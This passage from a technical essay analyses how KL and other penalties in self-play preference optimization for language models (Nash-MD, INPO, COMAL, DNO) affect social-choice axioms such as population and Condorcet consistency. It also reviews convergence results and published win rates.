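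The comparison with Borda is more favourable to Korkmaz, but it also depends on definitions. RLHF satisfies population consistency when the groups compare the same distribution of pairs, since two groups with the same policy must then have the same Borda scores, and so must the pool. The preference game has clearer advantages elsewhere: it makes better use of a given distance from the reference, and it resists a single rater better than RLHF's fitted rewards do. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) reports that RLHF's reward-modelling step fails nearly all of the foundational axioms, including majority consistency, Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency, which requires the ranking to agree with every pairwise majority whenever such a ranking exists. The regularized game fails these too when the penalty is strong. At τ = 1 in the 100-rater example, the majorities rank the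 responses c, a, b, but a gains the most probability.

A model that ignores the raters can satisfy definitions that allow for the reference. A policy that always equals the reference is population consistent, gives raters no reward for lying, keeps ratios constant on rescaled menus and has the best possible distortion among policies at distance zero from the reference. It also meets the relative Pareto condition if that condition allows a and b to gain equally. These axioms therefore also need a measure of how much the raters' preferences affect the policy.

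Strengthening the KL penalty lowers the limit on one rater's influence, 1/(2nτ), but raises the limit on how far the best rival's win rate can exceed 50%, τ log(1/μ_min). With 1,000 raters and ten equally likely responses, the two limits are equal at τ ≈ 0.015. At that strength, one rater can move at most 3.4 percentage points of probability, and no rival can win more than 53.4% of comparisons.

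## Whether other penalties lose the same axioms

KL divergence is one way to keep a policy near its reference. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) list several alternatives in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*. A chi-squared penalty guards against over-optimization, in which a model exploits errors in the learned preferences. Rewarding Tsallis entropy can produce sparse policies, which give many responses zero probability.

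Many such penalties are f-divergences, which have the form

Σ μ(y) f(π(y)/μ(y))

for some convex function f. With t standing for the ratio π(y)/μ(y), the choices of f that matter here are:

- t log t for the KL penalty used so far, KL(π, μ), often called reverse KL
- −log t for forward KL, which is KL(μ, π)
- t²/2 for chi-squared, which makes the penalty half the sum of π(y)²/μ(y)
- |t − 1|/2 for total variation.

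Two other penalties are not f-divergences. Squared length is half the sum of π(y)². It does not depend on the reference and pulls the policy towards uniform. Squared distance is half the sum of (π(y) − μ(y))². In every case, a weight λ multiplies the penalty, as τ does for KL.

The first three f-divergences have the same curvature at t = 1, so at equal weights they behave alike near the reference. When the penalty is strong, all three favor responses according to their Borda scores against the reference, as KL does.

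### Population consistency under any fixed penalty

Let R be any convex penalty that does not depend on the raters. A policy π is an equilibrium strategy exactly when no rival gains by departing from it:

M(π, q) ≥ λR(π) − λR(q) for every q.

For a fixed π, the left side is linear in the margins and the right side does not contain them. So if the inequality holds for two groups of raters, it holds for any weighted average of their margins, and π is also an equilibrium strategy for the pooled raters. The earlier proof for KL used the same linearity, but this one does not need a formula for the equilibrium. It also covers the KL budget, which is equivalent to a penalty that is zero within the limit and infinite beyond it.

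The proof requires the penalty to stay fixed when the groups merge. The affinity entropy that Liu and colleagues use to rate language models depends on which strategies have similar payoffs. Merging the groups can give different payoffs to strategies that were duplicates for one group, which changes the penalty, so the proof does not apply.

Ma and colleagues warned that Korkmaz's axioms can fail under other penalties. This applies to the relative form of Pareto efficiency, but not to population consistency. Suppose every rater ranks response a above b and b above c, and the reference gives them 30%, 1% and 69%. With squared distance as the penalty and λ = 5, b doubles to 2% while a rises only to 34.6%, although every rater prefers a to b. This cannot happen under an f-divergence, because a response with a higher average margin never has a lower ratio π(y)/μ(y).

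The limit on one rater's influence holds under more penalties. With the chi-squared penalty, the earlier argument gives the same limit as with KL, 1/(2nλ), because for any change d in the policy, the sum of d(y)²/μ(y) is at least the square of the sum of |d(y)|. With either squared penalty, the argument gives a limit that is larger by a factor equal to the number of responses.

### When a Condorcet winner can take everything

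Suppose both players always give the Condorcet winner c, and one of them considers moving a little probability to another response y. For each unit moved, the player loses M(c,y) in expected margin. It saves λ times the difference between the penalty's slope at c and its slope at y. The move does not pay if

M(c,y) ≥ λ × (slope at c − slope at y).

If this holds for every y, always giving c is an equilibrium. Checking small moves is enough because the penalty is convex.

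If the penalty is squared length, its slope for each response equals that response's probability. When the winner c has all the probability, the slope is 1 for c and 0 for any other response y. The winner therefore gets probability 1 whenever all its margins are at least λ. At λ = 0.1, majorities of 60–40 are enough.

Ma and colleagues used this penalty on votes from LM Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. They set its weight to 0.01 in units that double the margins, so a model with at least 50.5% support against each rival receives all the probability. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on English prompts that involved no code, mathematics or instruction following. In another experiment, they added a term that penalizes each model's price, which raises the threshold for expensive models. With a price weight of 0.3, the most expensive model needs 65.5% support against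 the cheapest to receive all the probability.

With the chi-squared penalty, the slope is π(y)/μ(y), so the margins must be at least λ/μ(c). Since no margin exceeds 1/2, even a unanimous winner c needs a reference probability μ(c) of at least 2λ, or 20% at λ = 0.1. A text with a reference probability of one in a million would need λ to be at most 0.0000005.

The chi-squared penalty also limits how much the probability of rare responses below the threshold can increase. It never multiplies a response's probability by more than 1 + 1/λ, which is 11 at λ = 0.1. Suppose there are two responses, and every rater prefers the one that the reference policy gives 1% of the time. At λ = 0.1, that response's probability rises to 6% under chi-squared and 60% under KL. The cap protects against a preference model that wrongly favours strange texts, but it also holds back rare texts that raters do prefer.

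A chi-squared penalty can favor a Condorcet winner more than KL does when the responses are common under the reference policy. In the 100-rater example with a uniform reference, c narrowly beats both a and b, while a beats b by 95 to 5. At a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, chi-squared gives c 58.3%, a 41.7% and b nothing, while KL gives them 53.8%, 41.1% and 5.1%. Under chi-squared, c is the most probable response up to λ = 0.25, compared with 0.18 under KL, and it gets all the probability when λ is at most 0.017.

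KL never allows exact selection because its slope, log t plus a constant, where t = π(y)/μ(y), falls to minus infinity as π(y) approaches zero. Giving a missing response a small enough probability therefore always reduces the weighted penalty by more than any loss in preference payoff. Adding another penalty to KL does not remove this effect. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) considers the sum of KL and chi-squared, whose slope of log t + t still falls to minus infinity at zero. Forward KL's slope does too, and it leaves losing responses more probability. With a 60–40 majority, an even reference and a penalty weight of 0.01, the losing response keeps 4.8% under forward KL and 0.005% under KL.

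Total variation avoids both the infinite slope and the dependence on μ(c). A winner gets probability 1 once its margins exceed λ, however rare it is in the reference. But the penalty for any policy is at most λ, so a response the reference would almost never produce is penalized hardly more than an ordinary one. The equilibrium can also jump as the margin changes. With two responses, it stays at the reference while the margin is below λ and gives the majority's choice probability 1 when the margin is above λ.

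The equilibrium under a strictly convex penalty changes continuously with the margins, so no such penalty with a fixed positive weight satisfies full Condorcet consistency.

### Identical copies

Let B be a set of identical copies with total probability π(B) and total reference probability μ(B). Moving probability among the copies changes no payoff, so a player divides π(B) in whatever way makes the penalty smallest. For an f-divergence, convexity gives

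Σ μ(b) f(π(b)/μ(b)) ≥ μ(B) f(π(B)/μ(B)),

where the sum runs over the copies, and the two sides are equal when the copies keep their reference proportions. The right side is the penalty for a single response with reference probability μ(B). Copies that share one response's reference probability therefore leave every other response where it was, under any f-divergence. The same merging turns the chi-squared threshold for a group of equivalent wordings C into λ/μ(C), which is much easier to meet than the threshold for one exact text.

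Squared distance treats copies differently. Its equilibrium condition is

π(y) = μ(y) + ((Mπ)(y) − t)/λ

for every response with positive probability, where t is now a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each copy gains or loses the same absolute amount, however small its share of the reference. Suppose raters prefer A to B by 60 to 40, the reference gives each half, and λ = 0.2. The equilibrium gives A 75%. If three copies of B share B's half, each copy loses probability separately, and A rises to 87.5%. Splitting A into three copies instead also raises A's total to 87.5%.

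Squared length has no reference for the copies to share. At the same weight, three copies of B lower A from 75% to 62.5%.

The squared penalties are also poorly suited to whole texts. If neither the policy nor the reference gives any single text more than 1% probability, the squared distance between them is at most 0.01, even if they have no texts in common. These penalties are better suited to a short list of alternatives, such as the models that Ma and colleagues compare.

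Every strictly convex penalty still has a problem with components, which are allowed to have members that raters rank against each other. Each such penalty yields a single equilibrium, so the earlier argument about three tied responses applies.

| Penalty | Population consistency | Condorcet winner c gets probability 1 | Copies sharing reference probability are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | Yes | Never | Yes |
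| Forward KL | Yes | Never | Yes |
| Chi-squared | Yes | If all margins are at least λ/μ(c) | Yes |
| Total variation | Yes | If all margins exceed λ | Yes |
| Squared length | Yes | If all margins are at least λ | No |
| Squared distance | Yes | If each margin M(c,y) is at least λ(1 − μ(c) + μ(y)) | No |

### Self-play training with different penalties

In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained language models by self-play with several of these penalties. They split about 60,000 prompts evenly across three rounds. In each round, the current model wrote five responses to each prompt, and PairRM, a small preference model, compared them in pairs. They added a penalty to the training loss of SPPO, an existing self-play method that has no penalty for moving away from the reference.

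The main test was AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length. The table gives results for Mistral-7B after the third round. Self-BLEU measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt overlap in wording, so lower scores mean more variety.

| Penalty | Adjusted win rate | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared | 30.0% | 0.739 |
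| KL | 34.2% | 0.691 |
| KL and forward KL | 35.4% | 0.714 |

The best penalty varied with the model. On LLaMA-3 8B, KL alone raised the adjusted win rate from 38.8% to 43.7%, the combination reached 41.8%, and forward KL alone lowered it below 37%. On Gemma-2 2B, KL raised it by only 1.3 points. Tang and colleagues also ran the unpenalized method on Mistral-7B for nine rounds. Its adjusted win rate peaked at 29.2% in the third round and fell to 24.5% by the ninth, while its answers grew about two thirds longer. They attribute the decline to over-optimization.

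These figures are evidence for using some penalty, but only weak evidence about which divergence is best. The weights differed (0.5 for KL and 0.1 for chi-squared). They also multiplied a term in the training loss, so they do not correspond to λ in the game. The chi-squared runs needed clipping at 10 to keep training stable.

Tang and colleagues did not test any of the axioms. A win rate against one fixed opponent does not measure whether the policy favours a response that beats every other. PairRM was the only judge, so there were no separate groups of raters to pool. Penalized models vary their wording more, as measured by self-BLEU, but self-BLEU does not measure whether adding a reworded answer would take probability from a different answer.

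### Varying the strength of a squared penalty

Ma and colleagues varied the strength of the squared-length penalty in a simulation with five agents and three voters, using weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, which correspond to λ between 0 and 0.5. They measured exploitability (the best rival's advantage when the penalty is left out) and an F1 score for how well the agents with positive probability matched the true set of winners.

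Neither measure changed significantly for weights up to 0.01, and both became slightly worse beyond that. The Condorcet threshold may be one reason they were stable at small weights. If each of three voters ranks the agents strictly, every majority is at least two to one, which is a lead of one third in their units. Any weight up to one third then leaves a Condorcet winner with all the probability, while at a weight of 1 only a unanimous winner keeps all of it.

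The F1 score rose slightly again between weights of 0.1 and 1. Ma and colleagues suggest that the penalty removes false winners by making the policy sparser. This explanation is doubtful because squared length is smallest for a uniform policy, so a larger weight tends to spread probability over more agents.

Exploitability is zero only for a maximal lottery, so it is more relevant to the axioms than a benchmark win rate is. But the sweep's reported results do not include how much probability Condorcet winners received, and the sweep did not test adding copies of agents or pooling groups of voters that shared an equilibrium. The F1 score depends only on which agents have positive probability. Under KL regularization, every agent in the reference has positive probability, so the score would depend on the cutoff below which a probability counts as zero.

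## What training algorithms converge to

The guarantees described so far apply to exact equilibria. Developers run a training algorithm for a limited time, and published algorithms are designed to reach different equilibria depending on how they use the reference policy. Some keep it fixed, some replace it during training, and some use KL divergence only to limit the size of each step.

### Methods that keep the reference fixed

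Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, aims at the regularized equilibrium. Each round turns the current policy π into a new policy π′ in three steps, where η is the step size:

1. Form a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference, q(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − ητ) μ(y)^(ητ). This pulls the policy slightly back towards the reference.
2. Find each response's win rate against the mixture, P(y, q).
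3. Raise the mixture's probability for responses that do well: π′(y) ∝ q(y) exp(η P(y, q)).

Munos and colleagues proved that if π* is the regularized equilibrium, then

KL(π*, π′) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*, π) + 2η².

If the step size η is constant, the last term never goes away, so η shrinks during training. After T rounds the divergence is then at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound applies to the final policy, so a developer does not have to store and average the earlier ones. The bound falls slowly when the penalty τ is weak. At τ = 0.008 it equals 125,000/(T + 1), which takes 1.25 million rounds to fall to 0.1.

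The fixed point shows where a constant step leads. If π′ = π, the three steps reduce to

π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp((Mq)(y)/τ),

so π is the best reply to the mixture q and not to itself. Putting this back into the first step shows that q is the regularized equilibrium for a slightly stronger penalty, τ/(1 − ητ).

This matters for the language-model version, which replaces ητ with a mixture weight β that developers tune separately from τ. By the same algebra, this version's target is the best reply to the equilibrium at penalty τ/(1 − β). The table shows this target for the 65/60/55 cycle with an even reference and τ = 0.008.

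| β | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 36.3% | 15.9% | 47.8% |
| 0.125 | 36.7% | 14.1% | 49.2% |
| 0.75 | 54.2% | 1.5% | 44.4% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 99.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

A small β barely changes the target, while a large β moves it towards the Borda winner. Population consistency still holds at every β, because q depends only on π and the reference, and the scores remain linear in the margins.

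*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2024) introduced INPO, which pulls the policy back towards the reference in the same way but measures win rates against the current policy. Its fixed point is the regularized equilibrium at any step size. The paper proved that the final policy converges at a rate of 1/T, provided the log-ratios between the policies and the reference stay bounded. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou et al., 2026) proved an exponential rate for the same update with small steps. At τ = 0.008, the exponential bound guarantees a tenfold reduction in divergence about every 36,000 rounds.

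INPO also avoids estimating win rates. It fits the new policy to pairs of responses, using only which response won each pair. The method is exact if both responses come from the current policy, but in the experiments the model generated eight answers to each prompt and was trained on the best against the worst. Suppose there are only two distinct answers, raters prefer one by 60 to 40, and the preference model always picks the answer most raters prefer. Every selected pair then favours the same answer, so the update is five times too large, as if the preference were unanimous. Treating every majority as unanimous helps Condorcet winners but breaks population consistency.

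### Methods that move the reference

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, and Liu and colleagues aim at the maximal lottery itself. Their algorithms solve the regularized game, make the solution the new reference, and repeat. If π_k is the solution of round k, the next one satisfies

π_{k+1}(y) ∝ π_k(y) exp((Mπ_{k+1})(y)/τ).

With two responses, each round multiplies the odds on the preferred response by e^(m/τ), so K rounds multiply them by e^(Km/τ), the same as a single round with penalty τ/K. A developer can therefore approach the maximal lottery by running more rounds, without solving a game with a weak penalty.

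For more responses, the argument uses the earlier bound on the distance to a maximal lottery p, with the last solution in place of the reference:

KL(p, π_{k+1}) ≤ KL(p, π_k) − KL(π_{k+1}, π_k).

Each round either moves the policy closer to every maximal lottery or leaves it unchanged. If the policy is unchanged, every response to which it gives positive probability has an average margin of zero against the policy. If it also gives positive probability to every available response, no other policy can beat it.

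The last condition explains why the convergence theorem of Liu and colleagues assumes that some maximal lottery gives positive probability to every response the initial model can give. They call this assumption mild, but it fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner. The earlier odds bound covers this case. If the winner beats every other response by at least d, its odds grow by at least a factor of e^(d/τ) in each round. In the 100-rater example at τ = 0.1, the winner's probability is 53.8% after one round and at least 98.7% after ten.

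Neither paper proves a convergence rate for the whole procedure. The linear rate that Wang and colleagues claim applies to each regularized game, and Liu and colleagues think a rate that holds for all games is unlikely. Their theorem does allow approximate solutions in each round, as long as the errors shrink fast enough.

### Which guarantees return

The route to the maximal lottery has its own properties when there are three or more responses. Adding up the logarithms of the first K rounds gives

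π_K(y) ∝ μ(y) exp((K/τ) × (average of (Mπ_k)(y) over the K rounds)).

After K rounds, the policy is therefore the best reply, at penalty τ/K, to the average of all K solutions. It generally differs from the equilibrium at τ/K. In the 65/60/55 cycle, for example, two rounds at τ = 0.1 give a, b and c probabilities of 47.0%, 17.9% and 35.1%, while one round at τ = 0.05 gives 43.7%, 19.6% and 36.6%.

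Population consistency, which the regularized equilibrium satisfies exactly, can fail along the way. Consider two groups of equal size:

| Margin | Group one | Group two | Equal pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.127 | −0.114 | 0.0065 |
| a over c | −0.114 | 0.127 | 0.0065 |
| b over c | 0.221 | −0.221 | 0 |

Group two has the same preferences as group one with b and c exchanged. After two rounds at τ = 0.04 from an even reference, both groups reach about 50% a, 25% b and 25% c, but the pooled raters reach only 41% a. The proof for a single round does not extend to two because the groups have different policies after the first round, when group one gives b 30% and c 24%, and group two gives b 24% and c 30%.

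Components fare better, at least when each round is a small step, because a component's total probability then changes just as a single response's would. The probability of each response y changes in proportion to π(y)(Mπ)(y), and when we add these changes over a component, the contests inside it cancel. In the earlier example, A and B tie, and every rater prefers the first of B's two versions to the second. With a fixed reference, A's probability rises from 50% to 66.7% as the penalty shrinks to zero. With a moving reference, A ends at about 60% if each round uses τ = 0.1 and about 51.5% if each uses τ = 1. All three outcomes are maximal lotteries, so moving the reference does not in general lead to the one closest to the starting model.

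Moving the reference restores Condorcet consistency by compounding majority preferences over rounds, but it also compounds the preference model's errors, because nothing holds the policy near the starting model any more. Suppose the preference model wrongly predicts that raters prefer a strange text by 55 to 45, and the starting model gives that text one time in a million. With a fixed reference and τ = 0.1, the error raises the text's odds by a factor of 1.65, however long training lasts. If the reference moves, the factor applies again in every round, and the text has more than half of the probability after 28 rounds.

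### KL divergence as a step size

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, penalize only the divergence from the previous policy. The ideal update is

π′(y) ∝ π(y) exp((Mπ)(y)/τ),

where τ now controls the step size. It differs from a round with a moving reference only in the opponent, which is the old policy instead of the new one. With two responses the opponent makes no difference, and both methods give the same result.

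In a cycle the opponent matters a great deal. Let p be a maximal lottery that gives every response some probability, so that it ties with every policy. If Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1, then

KL(p, π′) = KL(p, π) + log Z.

Since M(π,π) = 0, Z is at least 1 by Jensen's inequality, so the policy never gets closer to p and moves away unless it is already maximal. In the 65/60/55 cycle with τ = 0.1, starting from equal probabilities, one step raises the divergence from 0.087 to 0.116. One round with a moving reference lowers it to 0.065.

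The average of the policies can converge even when the latest policy cycles. Rosset and colleagues describe their algorithm as provably converging on average, but their main theorem bounds only the gap between the learned policy and the ideal update in a single iteration. They rely on earlier work by Swamy and colleagues for convergence of the average, and they expect the errors from each iteration to accumulate on top of that guarantee. They also show that each ideal update beats the policy before it, but this does not rule out cycling, because every policy in a cycle can beat the one before it, as when a beats b, b beats c and c beats a.

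Developers rarely deploy an average of many models. The practical version of Direct Nash Optimization returns the checkpoint that does best on validation data. It uses a DPO-style loss and trains on pairs with a large gap in quality, some of which include GPT-4 answers. Rosset and colleagues report that the method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 from 7% to 33%.

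The practical version of Magnetic Preference Optimization has the same weakness in cycles. Wang and colleagues save memory by replacing the opponent and the reference at the same time, so the opponent stays fixed between replacements. If training finishes before each replacement, the result is the best reply to the old policy, which is the update above. Their convergence theorem does not cover this update.

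Liu and colleagues cite several other methods from 2025 that use extragradient or optimistic updates. These methods predict the next opponent and then take a step against that prediction, which approximates a round with a moving reference without solving a whole game.

### Penalty strengths in published runs

The two-response formula turns a published τ into the reference disadvantage that a 60–40 preference can overcome, exp(0.1/τ).

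| Run | τ | Disadvantage overcome |
|---|---|---|
| COMAL on Llama-3, later stages | 0.033 | 20 to 1 |
| Nash-MD, strongest penalty tried | 0.02 | 148 to 1 |
| Nash-MD, chosen penalty | 0.008 | 268,000 to 1 |
| INPO | 0.0017 | 10²⁶ to 1 |
| COMAL, first stage | 0.00067 | 10⁶⁵ to 1 |

Between two 100-token answers, a factor of 268,000 makes up only for tokens that are on average 12% less probable. INPO's penalty would make up for tokens that are on average 45% less probable.

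At such weak penalties, the length of training probably limits the policy more than the penalty does. INPO ran for three iterations with τ equal to a third of its step-size parameter. In the two-response case, three exact iterations at that setting produce 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, of the equilibrium's shift in log-odds, and without the penalty they would produce all of it.

This affects how to read an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues removed the penalty. The model scored 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2 with the penalty and 41.6% without it. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical questions, it scored 37.8% with the penalty and 36.5% without it. They conclude that regularization helps, but the two runs may have differed mainly in how far they had moved, so the result is weak evidence about whether the regularized equilibrium is better than the maximal lottery.

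### Evidence from win rates

Munos and colleagues trained summarization models for 10,000 steps and had a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judge 2,000 pairs of summaries for each comparison. The best model used β = 0.125. The judge preferred it to the RLHF model 59.8% of the time and to the self-play model 59.2% of the time. It preferred the self-play model to the RLHF model 48.9% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution against using these results to rank the methods, since RLHF used a reward model and the others used a preference model.

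Their results also allow a partial test of whether training reached the equilibrium. No rival can have a penalized win rate above 50% against the regularized equilibrium. The self-play model was trained to reach exactly this equilibrium, but the β = 0.125 model scored 54.7% against the self-play model, with a margin of error of about three points. None of the 13 other models scored above 47.1% against the β = 0.125 model, which is consistent with its policy being near the equilibrium, though a rival trained specifically to beat it would be a harder test.

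The choice of judge changed the results considerably. On the penalized measure, which uses the preference model from training, self-play scored 74.1% against RLHF instead of 48.9%. The KL terms account for some of the difference. The rest would be expected if the model had learned the preference model's mistakes.

Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on safety prompts in three rounds. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to those of the starting model in 51.8% of comparisons after the first round, 69.9% after the second and 79.5% after the third. A version trained without self-play on the same number of prompts won 30.1% of comparisons and tied in most. Keeping the reference model fixed also gave worse results than replacing it.

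Liu and colleagues first tested COMAL on a game with three responses, where b beats a by 90 to 10, c beats b by 90 to 10 and a beats c by 80 to 20. The maximal lottery gives a, b and c probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. From a starting policy of 20%, 50% and 30%, iterated DPO, iterated IPO and SPPO cycled, INPO converged to a different policy, and COMAL reached the maximal lottery. With their τ of 0.1, solving the fixed-point equation gives a target for INPO of about 27.5%, 28.0% and 44.6%. A policy that always gives c beats that target 52.9% of the time.

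They then trained two language models on about 60,000 prompts over 18 iterations, replacing COMAL's reference policy every six iterations. An equal mixture of two reward models simulated raters with different tastes. The table shows how often COMAL's answers won.

| COMAL against | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| Iterated IPO | 60.2% | 56.9% |
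| INPO | 64.2% | 57.9% |

The Qwen figures are better evidence for moving the reference because all methods used the same penalty setting. On Llama-3, COMAL also switched to a much stronger penalty after the first six iterations, when INPO and iterated IPO with the weak penalty deteriorated quickly. COMAL beat INPO directly but did slightly worse against the starting model (90.4% versus INPO's 92.9% on Llama-3). This can happen because the game rewards a policy for doing well against its strongest rivals rather than for its margin over a weak one.

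The same reward models were used for training and judging, so these win rates cannot show whether the policy drifted toward responses that those models misjudge. COMAL's lead was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge. On Llama-3, COMAL scored 53.5% on AlpacaEval, against 51.6% for INPO, but its 41.3% on Arena-Hard was below iterated IPO's 43.8%. Its scores on general benchmarks stayed close to the starting model's, with a small loss in coding and a slightly larger one in reasoning. Changing the reference policy twice did not cause a general collapse, but the theory describes many more changes than that.

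### Tests of the axioms

A win rate above 50% against a few trained rivals is only indirect evidence about the axioms. The colour experiment of Maura-Rivero and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. In it, the self-play model kept choosing blue after green was added to the list. Each answer was a single word, so the raters' preferences and the correct outcome were known exactly. The experiment covers one case of Condorcet consistency and one of cloning consistency.

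The colour experiment cannot show what a KL penalty does. The theorem linking these methods to maximal lotteries applies to the game without a penalty. With a uniform reference policy, blue is the most probable colour in the solution to the fixed-point equation at every τ below 0.43, so a run with any penalty in the table above should pick the same colour as a run without one. Testing the penalty would require measuring blue's probability at several values of τ, or using a reference policy that strongly favours red.

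None of these experiments tests Condorcet or cloning consistency on freely written answers. They also don't test population consistency, because none of them trains models on two groups of raters separately and then on the pooled group.

### From the equilibrium to a trained model

Even a perfect algorithm finds the equilibrium of the estimated preferences rather than the true ones. The preference model of Munos and colleagues agreed with human ratings about 78% of the time on a test set of high-confidence comparisons. The earlier bound for groups that almost agree, applied to the true and estimated margins, shows how accurate the estimates must be when the penalty is weak. If no response's average margin is off by more than δ, the probabilities change by at most δ/τ in total. At τ = 0.008, the bound no longer rules out any change once the error reaches 1.6 percentage points. In the two-response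 case at the same τ, estimating a 60–40 preference as 58–42 makes the final odds 12 times smaller.

Training also differs from the algorithms in the theorems. Nash-MD solves an optimization problem in each round, but its language-model version takes a single gradient step. This version mixes the policies one token at a time, which gives a different distribution from mixing them over whole texts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires nearly solving each regularized game and that no known method does this reliably for a neural network.

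The proofs also treat the probability of each response to each prompt as a separate quantity. A language model computes all of these probabilities from shared parameters, so raising the probability of one response changes the probabilities of similar responses and of responses to other prompts. If the probabilities of similar wordings rise and fall together, a trained model could be less sensitive to near-duplicates than the exact equilibrium. It could also apply a majority's preference on one prompt to another prompt where the majority prefers the opposite.
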